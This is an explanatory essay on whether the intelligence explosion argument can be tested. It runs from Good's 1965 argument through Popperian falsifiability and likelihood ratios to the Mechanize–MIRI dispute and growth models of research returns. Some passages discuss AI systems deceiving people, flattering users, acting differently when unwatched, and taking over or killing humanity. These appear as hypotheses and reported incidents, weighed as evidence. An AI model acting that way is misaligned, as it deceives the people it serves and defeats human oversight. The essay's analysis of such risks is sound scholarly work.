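# Can the intelligence explosion argument be tested? From the charge of unfalsifiability to measurable quantities

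## The argument for an intelligence explosion, and what testing it would mean

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in artificial intelligence (AI) progress, caused by AI systems doing AI research, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. For decades, people discussed the idea mostly on internet forums and in popular books. By 2026, leading AI companies were talking about having an AI system do more and more of the work of building its successor, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many warnings about AI depend on that prospect, and critics have called them unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them.

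### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can.
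4. Each better machine can in turn design one that is better still.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

The first three steps are close to true by definition, and the fourth, as Ord points out, is implicit in Good's text. Good took for granted that the fifth step follows from the fourth, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion.

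Simple arithmetic gives a reason to question it. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10% better, the second designs a third that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as step 4 requires, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If every machine is instead a full 10% better than the last, and each design takes a year, the result is steady growth of 10% a year rather than an explosion.

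The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a case with a very different outcome. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and in theory infinitely many fit into four years. The gain in intelligence per generation is still 10%, and only the time between generations has changed. Ord calls this quantity the generation time and considers it neglected.

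So steps 1 to 4 are compatible with a fizzle, steady growth or an explosion. Which one happens is an empirical question about how large the gains are and how quickly they come. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the process. The paper reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. That is a far stronger claim than a dramatic speed-up, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to literally happen.

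Chalmers also points out a second assumption, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Without it, one could not call one machine "better" than another. Anyone who wants to test the argument therefore needs a scale for measuring intelligence.

### The feedback loop and its units

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman, while the modern version starts earlier, with AI systems that do part of the work of AI researchers. Better AI systems supply more research labour, which leads to better algorithms (the methods by which companies train and run AI systems), which in turn yield better AI systems. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the core feedback loop. Human researchers and computer chips are inputs from outside the loop, and much of the dispute concerns what would happen if those inputs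 stopped growing. If progress kept speeding up even then, the acceleration would be self-sustaining.

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

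Computing power, or "compute", is classified by its use. Training compute goes into making the final model, experiment compute into testing research ideas, and inference compute into running finished models, including models that do research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains with three times the chips, using algorithms twice as efficient, has six times the effective compute.

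Economists use elasticity to describe how strongly one part of the loop affects the next. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 5% more capable (an elasticity of 0.5), that this adds 4% to the research effort (0.8), and that the added effort speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 2% (0.5). The product is 0.2, so a 10% change at the start of the loop produces a 2% change at the end. One elasticity close to zero is enough to bring the whole product close to zero. Elasticities can also change over time, and Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that AI progress will come in spurts as easy improvements run out or a neglected part of the work becomes the obstacle.

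The remaining quantity is the capability of the AI systems themselves, for which two scales are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A statistical fit estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, so twice the score does not mean twice the capability.

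The evaluation organisation METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take such a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

Neither scale is perfect. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a program can check, and that doing well on those does not show the other abilities that self-improvement would need. This is a good reason not to read too much into a score, but it is a weaker objection to the loop than it may seem. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and some of that work is easy to check, such as by measuring whether a program runs faster. Cunningham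 and colleagues allow for this case, in which AI systems improve quickly at optimising algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind.

### What counts as a test

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Suppose someone claims that a die is loaded but won't say how. No run of throws can prove the claim wrong, because whichever number comes up most often can be called the favoured one. If the claim is instead that the die shows a six one third of the time, a long run with few sixes would count heavily against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his favourite contrast was between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory of gravity could have failed when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of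 1919, whereas Freud's psychoanalysis could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dives in to save one.

A prediction without a deadline can't be refuted by waiting. If someone claims that a die will some day show ten sixes in a row, no number of failures proves them wrong, because the die can always be thrown again. The same is true of the claim that there will some day be an intelligence explosion. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, as Chalmers reports, and none had appeared by then. This refuted his forecast of the machine, but not his argument about what would happen once such a machine existed.

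A claim can thus be testable in principle but not in practice. If nobody may throw the friend's die until the game begins and everyone's money is on the table, the throws will settle the question too late to be useful. But someone can float the die in salt water beforehand and see whether the same face keeps turning up. Measuring the links of the feedback loop is a similar test, because it can be done without waiting for the explosion. It also has practical limits. How much inference compute AI companies use for research is a simple accounting question, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. Such limits can change. On Popper's account, Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun made no prediction that could fail when he proposed it, but became testable when later astronomers worked out how to test it.

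### Excuses, good and bad

Now suppose the game has begun, and 100 throws give 17 sixes, about what a fair die would give. The friend still believes the original die was loaded, and says somebody must have swapped it. The friend could be right, because any prediction about the throws also assumes that this is the same die, that the table is level and that nobody has miscounted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction in physics shows that something in the whole group of assumptions is wrong, but not what. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, supposed that there was an unknown planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and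 the error was in Newton's theory.

Popper held that an extra assumption is legitimate in such a rescue if it leads to new predictions that could themselves fail. The assumption that somebody swapped the dice meets this rule, because somebody should then have the loaded die. The assumption that the loading only works when nobody is counting doesn't meet it, because no count of the rolls could show it to be false.

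The same rule applies to an intelligence explosion that fails to arrive on schedule. If a believer blames a shortage of chips, we can check that claim against sales figures. Chalmers limited the acceptable excuses, which he called defeaters, to disasters, a lack of will to build such machines, and active prevention. He observed that if "defeater" meant anything that stops an explosion, the conclusion would be close to trivial. Sceptics can misuse excuses too. If they predict that a bottleneck will halt progress and progress then speeds up, they can always say that the bottleneck is a little further on.

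### Evidence by degrees

Most evidence makes a claim somewhat more or less likely rather than refuting it outright. The standard measure of this change is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. The odds of the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

The loaded die is Good's own illustration, from his survey *Weight of Evidence*. A six has a probability of 1/3 with the loaded die and 1/6 with a fair one, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. A throw that is not a six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with a fair one, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5. Ten throws with four sixes multiply the odds by 2⁴ × 0.8⁶, or about 4.2. Someone who began at even odds should now put the odds that the die is loaded at about four to one,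 which is reason for suspicion but far from proof.

Good had used this method in practice as Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Turing took the logarithm of these ratios so that the weights of separate pieces of evidence could be added. In Turing's unit, the deciban, a six adds about three and any other throw subtracts about one.

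Weighing evidence in this way requires a rival hypothesis, since such weights serve mainly to decide between pairs of hypotheses (Good, 2003, *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*). If both hypotheses predict an observation equally well, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. An observation is therefore useful only if the two sides would have predicted it differently, which rules out much of what people offer as evidence about an intelligence explosion. For example, both believers and sceptics expect AI to improve quickly while companies buy ever more chips and hire ever more staff.

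### Turning a claim into a test

Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). Operationalizing a claim means setting such criteria by naming something observable, a threshold and a date. For the claim that the die is loaded, the criterion could be at least 25 sixes in 100 throws tonight. A fair die reaches that threshold about two times in a hundred, and the loaded one falls short about three times in a hundred, so the result would nearly settle the question. Someone must still decide how to count a die that lands leaning against a glass. Popper accepted that every test ends in an agreement of this sort, and compared it to a jury's verdict.

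An operational claim about the intelligence explosion might be that, before the end of 2028, the training compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score will fall tenfold within twelve months at a company whose stock of chips has not grown for a year. The figures are only illustrative. The condition about chips is important because a company with more chips could achieve the gain by running many more experiments, and the result would then be weak evidence that AI labour had caused it.

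Four quantities from the loop can be studied this way. The first is the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, which should rise if AI labour is already making a difference. The second is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Effort here combines human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute. If r is 2, doubling effort quadruples efficiency; if r is one half, it raises efficiency by about 40%. The third is the role of compute, which could slow the loop if a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, or speed it up if the income from better AI bought more chips. The fourth is the share of AI research that AI can do. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as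 fast.

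## The charge that the argument cannot be tested

The best-known version of the charge comes from *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The reply calls the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable". The book's title summarises what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of an intelligence explosion since the 2000s. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the matter, but their charge still deserves an answer.

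### A theory that fits whatever happens

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals very different from ours, and that once such systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. They support this by comparing training to evolution. It would have been hard to predict from watching natural selection that humans would come to love ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what goals an AI system will have from how its developers trained it.

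Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about today's chatbots, since these come out of the same kind of training as a future superintelligence would. They admit that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence itself. Millions of people use chatbots every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot repeatedly trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. But a person's friendly behavior could also hide bad intentions. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be generous or could be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence no one takes the second possibility seriously.

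A more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory explains events only after they have happened. The two were writing about the dangers of AI long before there were language models, and according to Barnett and colleagues they did not predict that systems as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly. When such systems arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares maintained that their theory had always allowed for them. They may have reinterpreted their earlier claims, or those claims may have been vague enough from the start to allow for anything.

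Matthew Barnett had already made a related complaint in May 2024, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024). By his account, several people at MIRI put the probability of doom this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development, while his own figure was below 20%. He argued that a model of reality that justifies so much confidence in doom should also yield new predictions about the years before it. He knew of no major prediction of this kind that MIRI had got right in 20 years.

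The charge is strongest as a point about arithmetic. The probabilities that a theory gives to the possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and whichever one occurs, the theory's defenders say they would have given it 90%. Those probabilities add up to 270%, so even if the theory is compatible with all three outcomes, it can't have predicted them all. Publishing the probabilities beforehand prevents this mistake, which people can otherwise make without noticing.

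Some critics also complain that the theory's early predictions were wrong, which conflicts with the charge that it cannot be tested. A commenter in the MIRI thread recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program in a basement, had mocked neural networks, and had played down the importance of compute. If this recollection is accurate, the failed predictions are evidence against one version of the intelligence explosion, in which a few programmers set it off with modest hardware, but they also show that this version was testable.

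### Testable against what?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, replied in the same thread by asking whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions for the next several years. Kokotajlo then pointed out that his views were similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. If the views are similar, Barnett's complaint seems to be about how MIRI presents and defends its theory rather than about the theory itself.

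Kokotajlo argues that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Calling a theory unfalsifiable means that it makes the same predictions as some rival, in which case the rival is just as unfalsifiable. In his view, MIRI's theories of doom and the usual theories without doom predict the same things until it is basically too late. This is unfortunate for everyone who has to decide what to do, but it doesn't count against either side. He also thinks the critics have changed their objection. They used to say that human-level AI was not coming, and they objected that the remaining disagreement was untestable only after accumulating evidence had led them to accept that it was coming.

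Another commenter objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. A look out of the window can refute either the theory that the sky is green or the theory that it is not, but no observation can refute a theory that it could be either. The same commenter gave a real example from a list of predictions drawn from MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which included the claim that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. No number of failed attempts could refute this, since the claim is only that an AI can do it, not that one will do it by a given date.

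An example with invented probabilities shows what is right in each position. Suppose a company's stock of chips stays fixed for a year while AI systems take over more of its research. Three people give probabilities for how the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency will change.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Believer in acceleration | Believer in bottlenecks | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
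| Slows down | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Stays the same | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Speeds up | 70% | 10% | 33% |

If growth speeds up, the likelihood ratio between the two believers is 70 to 10, so the odds move sevenfold towards acceleration. If growth stays the same, the ratio is 20 to 60, so the odds move threefold towards bottlenecks. If the first believer had written down the same figures as the second, the ratio would be one whatever happened, and the result would favour neither of them. So Kokotajlo is right that evidence tests theories against each other.

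The undecided column is the counterpart of the theory that the sky could be any colour, but evidence can still change its odds. If growth stays the same, its odds relative to the bottleneck view fall by almost half. If growth speeds up, they rise more than threefold, while those of the acceleration view rise sevenfold. Evidence moves the odds of a vague theory less in either direction, which is fair. It is objectionable, however, to fill in the column only after seeing the result, because no likelihood ratio is then available. Here the critics have a point that Kokotajlo's definition leaves out. He does allow for it elsewhere, saying that falsifiability is useful for judging people, such as fortune-tellers who avoid any prediction that their clients would not have made themselves. On that measure he rates MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI.

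He also had an answer for predictions without a deadline. A theory that something will happen some day must give some probability to its happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against the theory. The longer the period over which the theory spreads that probability, the weaker the evidence from each day. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion with equal probability in each of the next ten years should halve the odds that their theory is true after five years without one. If the period is a hundred years, they should cut the odds by only 5%.

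When two theories have predicted the same observations so far, people are left with the odds they started with. Barnett's 20% corresponds to odds of one to four and MIRI's 80% to odds of four to one, a sixteenfold difference that evidence both sides expected can't narrow. Barnett knows this, and bases his low figure on the record of earlier technologies, which did not wipe anyone out. That record may be a good reason for a low starting figure, but it doesn't show that any prediction of MIRI's has failed.

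### Untestable for now

The mathematician David Sumpter, of Uppsala University, made the charge against the intelligence explosion itself twelve years before the Mechanize essay. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013), he imagines a Mesopotamian 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot for the first time and predicts carriages without horses, flying chariots, and one day a bomb that can destroy a city. The neighbours call this nonsense and suggest using a chariot to bring in the harvest, which leads to the four-wheeled waggon.

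Sumpter agrees that the Mesopotamian was right about the future, but he sides with the neighbours. A passing chariot is evidence that somebody could build a waggon, but almost no evidence about bombs. By "nonsense" he means a claim without support in the data, whether or not it later comes true. He therefore objects that people had no good reason to believe the prediction at the time, not that an untestable prediction must be false.

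Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replied the next day in *No nonsense* (Häggström, 2013), published on the same blog, which is his own. He was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but thought that scientists could study the question. He compared it to predicting the climate in 2100. Nobody can test such a prediction directly either, so climate scientists test its parts, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle, and deduce the rest. His more drastic example is the claim that a newborn baby would not survive 30 minutes in a tank of fuming nitric acid. As far as he knows, nobody has tested this, but everyone can be certain of it from chemistry and physiology.

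He also warned against treating a difficult achievement as an improbable one. He had finished all 16 Gothenburg half marathons he had started, and put his chance of finishing the next at 97%, against 99.5% for completing its first 500 metres. Finishing the race is many times harder than running 500 metres, but only slightly less likely. Sumpter replied in the comments that this forecast is reliable because many earlier races had confirmed the model behind it. For an intelligence explosion, he said he didn't know whether to start from computer chips, biology or programs that play quiz games, and that each of these models would contain many numbers that no data could settle.

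That was a fair description of the field in 2013. Sumpter and Häggström came close to agreement for a while, when Sumpter accepted that such claims lie on a spectrum of evidence rather than beyond the reach of science. But he then repeated that the intelligence explosion was nonsense and "at present" unscientific. Häggström admitted that research on it was very poor compared with established sciences, and he named the return on cognitive investment as a key open problem. Yudkowsky had discussed that return the same year by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each event sets off k further events on average. The reaction dies out if k is less than one and runs away if k is well above one. The returns to research effort, r, play a similar role in the modern argument. Sumpter wanted data before theory, and researchers can now estimate r from a good deal of data on algorithms and research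 budgets.

Yudkowsky's reply, that "predicting endpoints is easier than predicting intermediate points", is harder to assess. This is sometimes true. Commenters in the MIRI thread gave two examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed after an hour, although nobody can say when, and a strong chess program is sure to beat a human with moves that no human can foresee. Barnett answered that in chemistry we know from theory and experiment that a reaction will settle into a particular state, but he had seen no comparable argument that advanced AI leads to one particular outcome however people develop it.

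Another participant proposed a sensible standard. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth need not know its colour, but should be able to say where it will appear in the sky next month. Similarly, someone who predicts an intelligence explosion need not know which company will start it or what the algorithms will look like, but the feedback loop should be visible in some form beforehand, unless the theory explains why not. If the argument is that AI labour speeds up research, then partial automation should affect the speed of research, even if bottlenecks keep the effect small at first.

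A reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that certain kinds of deception may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for worrying about them has to rest on logic. This could well be true, and the danger could still be real even though it would be hard to check. But a probability of 80% would need an argument strong enough to replace the observations that would usually support such a figure.

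### Speed, motives and outcome

The critics and their opponents have been arguing about several claims at once. In his 2024 comment, Barnett summarised MIRI's argument as a chain in which a powerful AI with its own long-term goals will improve itself very rapidly, its goals will have almost nothing to do with ours, and so it will take over the world and kill everyone. The chain contains claims about speed, motives and outcome, and any of them could be true without the others. AI might improve explosively and remain friendly, improve slowly and turn out hostile, or be hostile and fail to win. Lawfare's review of the book identified similar open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

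The Mechanize essay is mainly about motives. Most of its theoretical part criticizes the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it. Evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues conclude that developers have much finer control over an AI system's motives than evolution had over those of humans. If they are right, their conclusion weakens the claim about motives, but it has no bearing on how quickly AI will improve.

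The dispute over evidence also concerns AIs' motives. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents including a ChatGPT update that made it extremely sycophantic and chatbots that fed users' delusions. They write that this is just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, in contrast to the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. This is a claim about a likelihood ratio. If such incidents had a probability of 80% under alien drives and 40% if niceness is easy, observing them would double the odds of alien drives. Their absence would have had probabilities of 20% and 60%, and would have cut the odds to a third of what they were. Anyone who counts the incidents as support must therefore accept that their absence would have counted against the theory, which makes it falsifiable. If Yudkowsky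 and Soares would have been equally confident without the incidents, they can't cite them as evidence.

The result also depends on which theory the alien-drives theory is compared with. Barnett and colleagues reply that flattery and antisemitism are human behaviours, so a theory of human drives predicts the listed incidents at least as well. The incidents therefore don't favour alien drives over human ones. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line rebuttal, answers that human drives would be little comfort, given what humans have done to each other. S.K. also disputes what the good behaviour of current systems shows, arguing that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If so, both theories predict peaceful chatbots, and the millions of friendly conversations barely change the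 odds. Each additional conversation also adds very little evidence, because they all come from a few models with much the same training.

The question of speed also arises in the essay's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that humanity gets only one try. In their view, engineers have to test their methods on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between these two levels of power. Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but too weak to conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through this range and that developers will find and fix faults along the way, as they did with cars and planes. Their evidence is that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

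But developers need time to fix problems, and AI could cross a wide range of capability quickly. GPT-1 appeared in 2018 and GPT-5 in 2025. If it takes six months to release a system, see what goes wrong and correct it, seven years allow 14 rounds of correction. If an intelligence explosion compressed the same progress into seven months, there would be time for only one. AI systems might also speed up the repairs, though probably not the wait to see what happens in the world. Barnett and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if AI went instantaneously from weak to all-powerful, but an explosion lasting several months would be enough to weaken it.

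Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends less on speed. They compare AI to dragons that somebody tries to enslave, and say that it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow, because once fully grown they will roast their owners. Their critics at Mechanize object that nobody knows how dragons would behave. Still, evidence about the speed of AI progress could damage the critics' case more than the book's. If measurements showed that automated research speeds up progress only slightly, the case for fixing problems step by step would be stronger, but Yudkowsky and Soares could keep their view of AI's motives. If measurements showed that a rapid explosion was likely, the critics would lose much of their reason for confidence.

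The speed of algorithmic progress, the returns to research effort, the role of compute and the share of research that AI can do bear only on the claim about speed. No value of r, whether low or well above one, would establish whether an AI system would be hostile or whether a hostile system could defeat humanity. Someone could accept every measurement and still expect a rapid improvement in human life, as Barnett does from AI in general, or a slow catastrophe. Claims about motives require separate tests, such as experiments on how training changes what models do when there are signs that nobody is watching.

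Answering the charge for the claim about speed requires predictions made in advance, about systems that exist, on which rivals disagree. "AI will be much better in 2028" is a prediction made in advance, but believers and sceptics both expect it. The list of chatbot incidents concerns real systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares compiled it after the incidents. Sceptics must meet the same standard, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the rapid growth that an intelligence explosion requires. Some forecasters have already put dates and numbers on their expectations, so others can score them. To test whether AI will accelerate research or bottlenecks will hold it back, both sides would have to say beforehand how much faster research should go when AI does a given share of it, and what result would change their minds.

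## The view that automated research would keep accelerating

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on how much an AI system gains by applying its abilities to AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. He treated it as a problem for economics, which has long studied investments that pay for further investments.

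Yudkowsky described what would follow from low, middling and high returns. If every gain in ability takes exponentially more work than the last, a million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one, and daily life changes little. If the returns resemble those of the world economy so far, AI raises economic growth gradually, perhaps until output doubles every year or even every month, and people have some time to react. If the returns are much higher, an AI system that can rewrite its own code soon becomes far more capable than everyone else.

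Yudkowsky's main example was computer chips, whose speed was doubling about every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speed would in theory become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky used this calculation to argue that faster engineers should improve chips faster, unless chip design happened to become much harder just as AI took over the work. He did not take the 36 months literally. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar calculation in 1985.

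He also thought history ruled out a more gradual obstacle. If chip design had always been getting harder steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, should have made less than exponential progress, yet chips improved exponentially for decades. But the number of engineers also grew, so this record doesn't rule out such an obstacle. Suppose the workforce doubles every year, and each doubling yields 0.8 doublings of chip speed. Chip speed will then grow exponentially as long as the workforce keeps doubling, but its growth rate would fall if programs did the same work.

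The useful comparison is between the growth of progress and the growth of effort. Yudkowsky noted in passing that Intel's investment in research and factories had grown exponentially, but more slowly than computing power. If effort is measured by spending, this puts r above one for chips.

He gave no such figure for AI. He proposed that each side write down curves linking investment to output and say which of them the historical record rules out, and he expected this to give "mostly qualitative yes-or-no answers". He himself expected an explosion but did not claim to know how fast it would proceed. He also foresaw that critics could call his thesis impossible to defeat, because a superintelligence might discover methods that nobody has thought of. He agreed that an argument relying on such discoveries is "insensitive to reality", but replied that his was meant to work without them. His argument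 therefore depends on the size of the returns on investment, which he left for others to measure.

### How the growth model works

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress by human researchers. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI research means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

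Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, and doubling efficiency divides it by 2^β. Suppose a company doubles its research staff once and then stops hiring. The growth rate jumps, then falls as ideas get harder to find, returning to its old level once efficiency has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, counting only labour as effort and holding experiment compute fixed.

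A company with human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to keep up a steady growth rate, since better algorithms do not produce more people. After full automation they do produce more researchers. If AI systems need half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so labour grows in proportion to efficiency. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives:

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

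Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because it adds labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the added labour outweighs the difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

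The step from efficiency to labour is less secure than the algebra. If AI systems need less compute to run, a company can run more copies of them. But existing estimates of r measure the compute needed to train a system, and savings there give a company a more capable system rather than more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent recent statement of the position, with co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes that such a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but describes this assumption as "potentially questionable". The assumption could also understate the gain, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. Ord says that the model describes a "labour explosion", and treats it as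 something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

### A worked example

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, that is about 0.89 times as long for an r of 1.2, and about 1.19 times as long for an r of 0.8. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the others follow like this:

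| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 14.3 months | 12.0 months | 10.7 months |
| 3rd | 17.0 months | 12.0 months | 9.5 months |
| 4th | 20.2 months | 12.0 months | 8.5 months |
| 5th | 24.0 months | 12.0 months | 7.6 months |
| 10th | 57.1 months | 12.0 months | 4.2 months |
| All ten together | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

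Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. This gain would take about 25 years if r is 0.8 but about six years if r is 1.2, and the difference between those values is well within the uncertainty of historical estimates of r.

With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after about nine years. In reality, algorithms can only become so efficient, and r must fall below 1 as they approach the limit. The equation also ignores the generation time, which is how long each turn of the loop takes. Ord shows that if each turn takes at least a week, for example, growth can still be faster than exponential but can never become infinite.

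When r is above 1, how quickly progress speeds up also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

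A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep the figure below two. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use an exponent of 0.3, which allows for duplicated work and for research needing experiments as well as labour. With that exponent and Chan and colleagues' r and starting point, a tenfold acceleration takes about six years instead of 17 months. The acceleration is self-sustaining in both calculations, but only the faster one looks much like an intelligence explosion.

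### The Forethought simulation

In their paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden examine how large and how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. Such an explosion would be driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. They build on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

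The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This causes an immediate jump in the speed of research, before the feedback loop has had any effect. After that, progress speeds up or slows down according to r, which itself falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

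| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r), counting labour only | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

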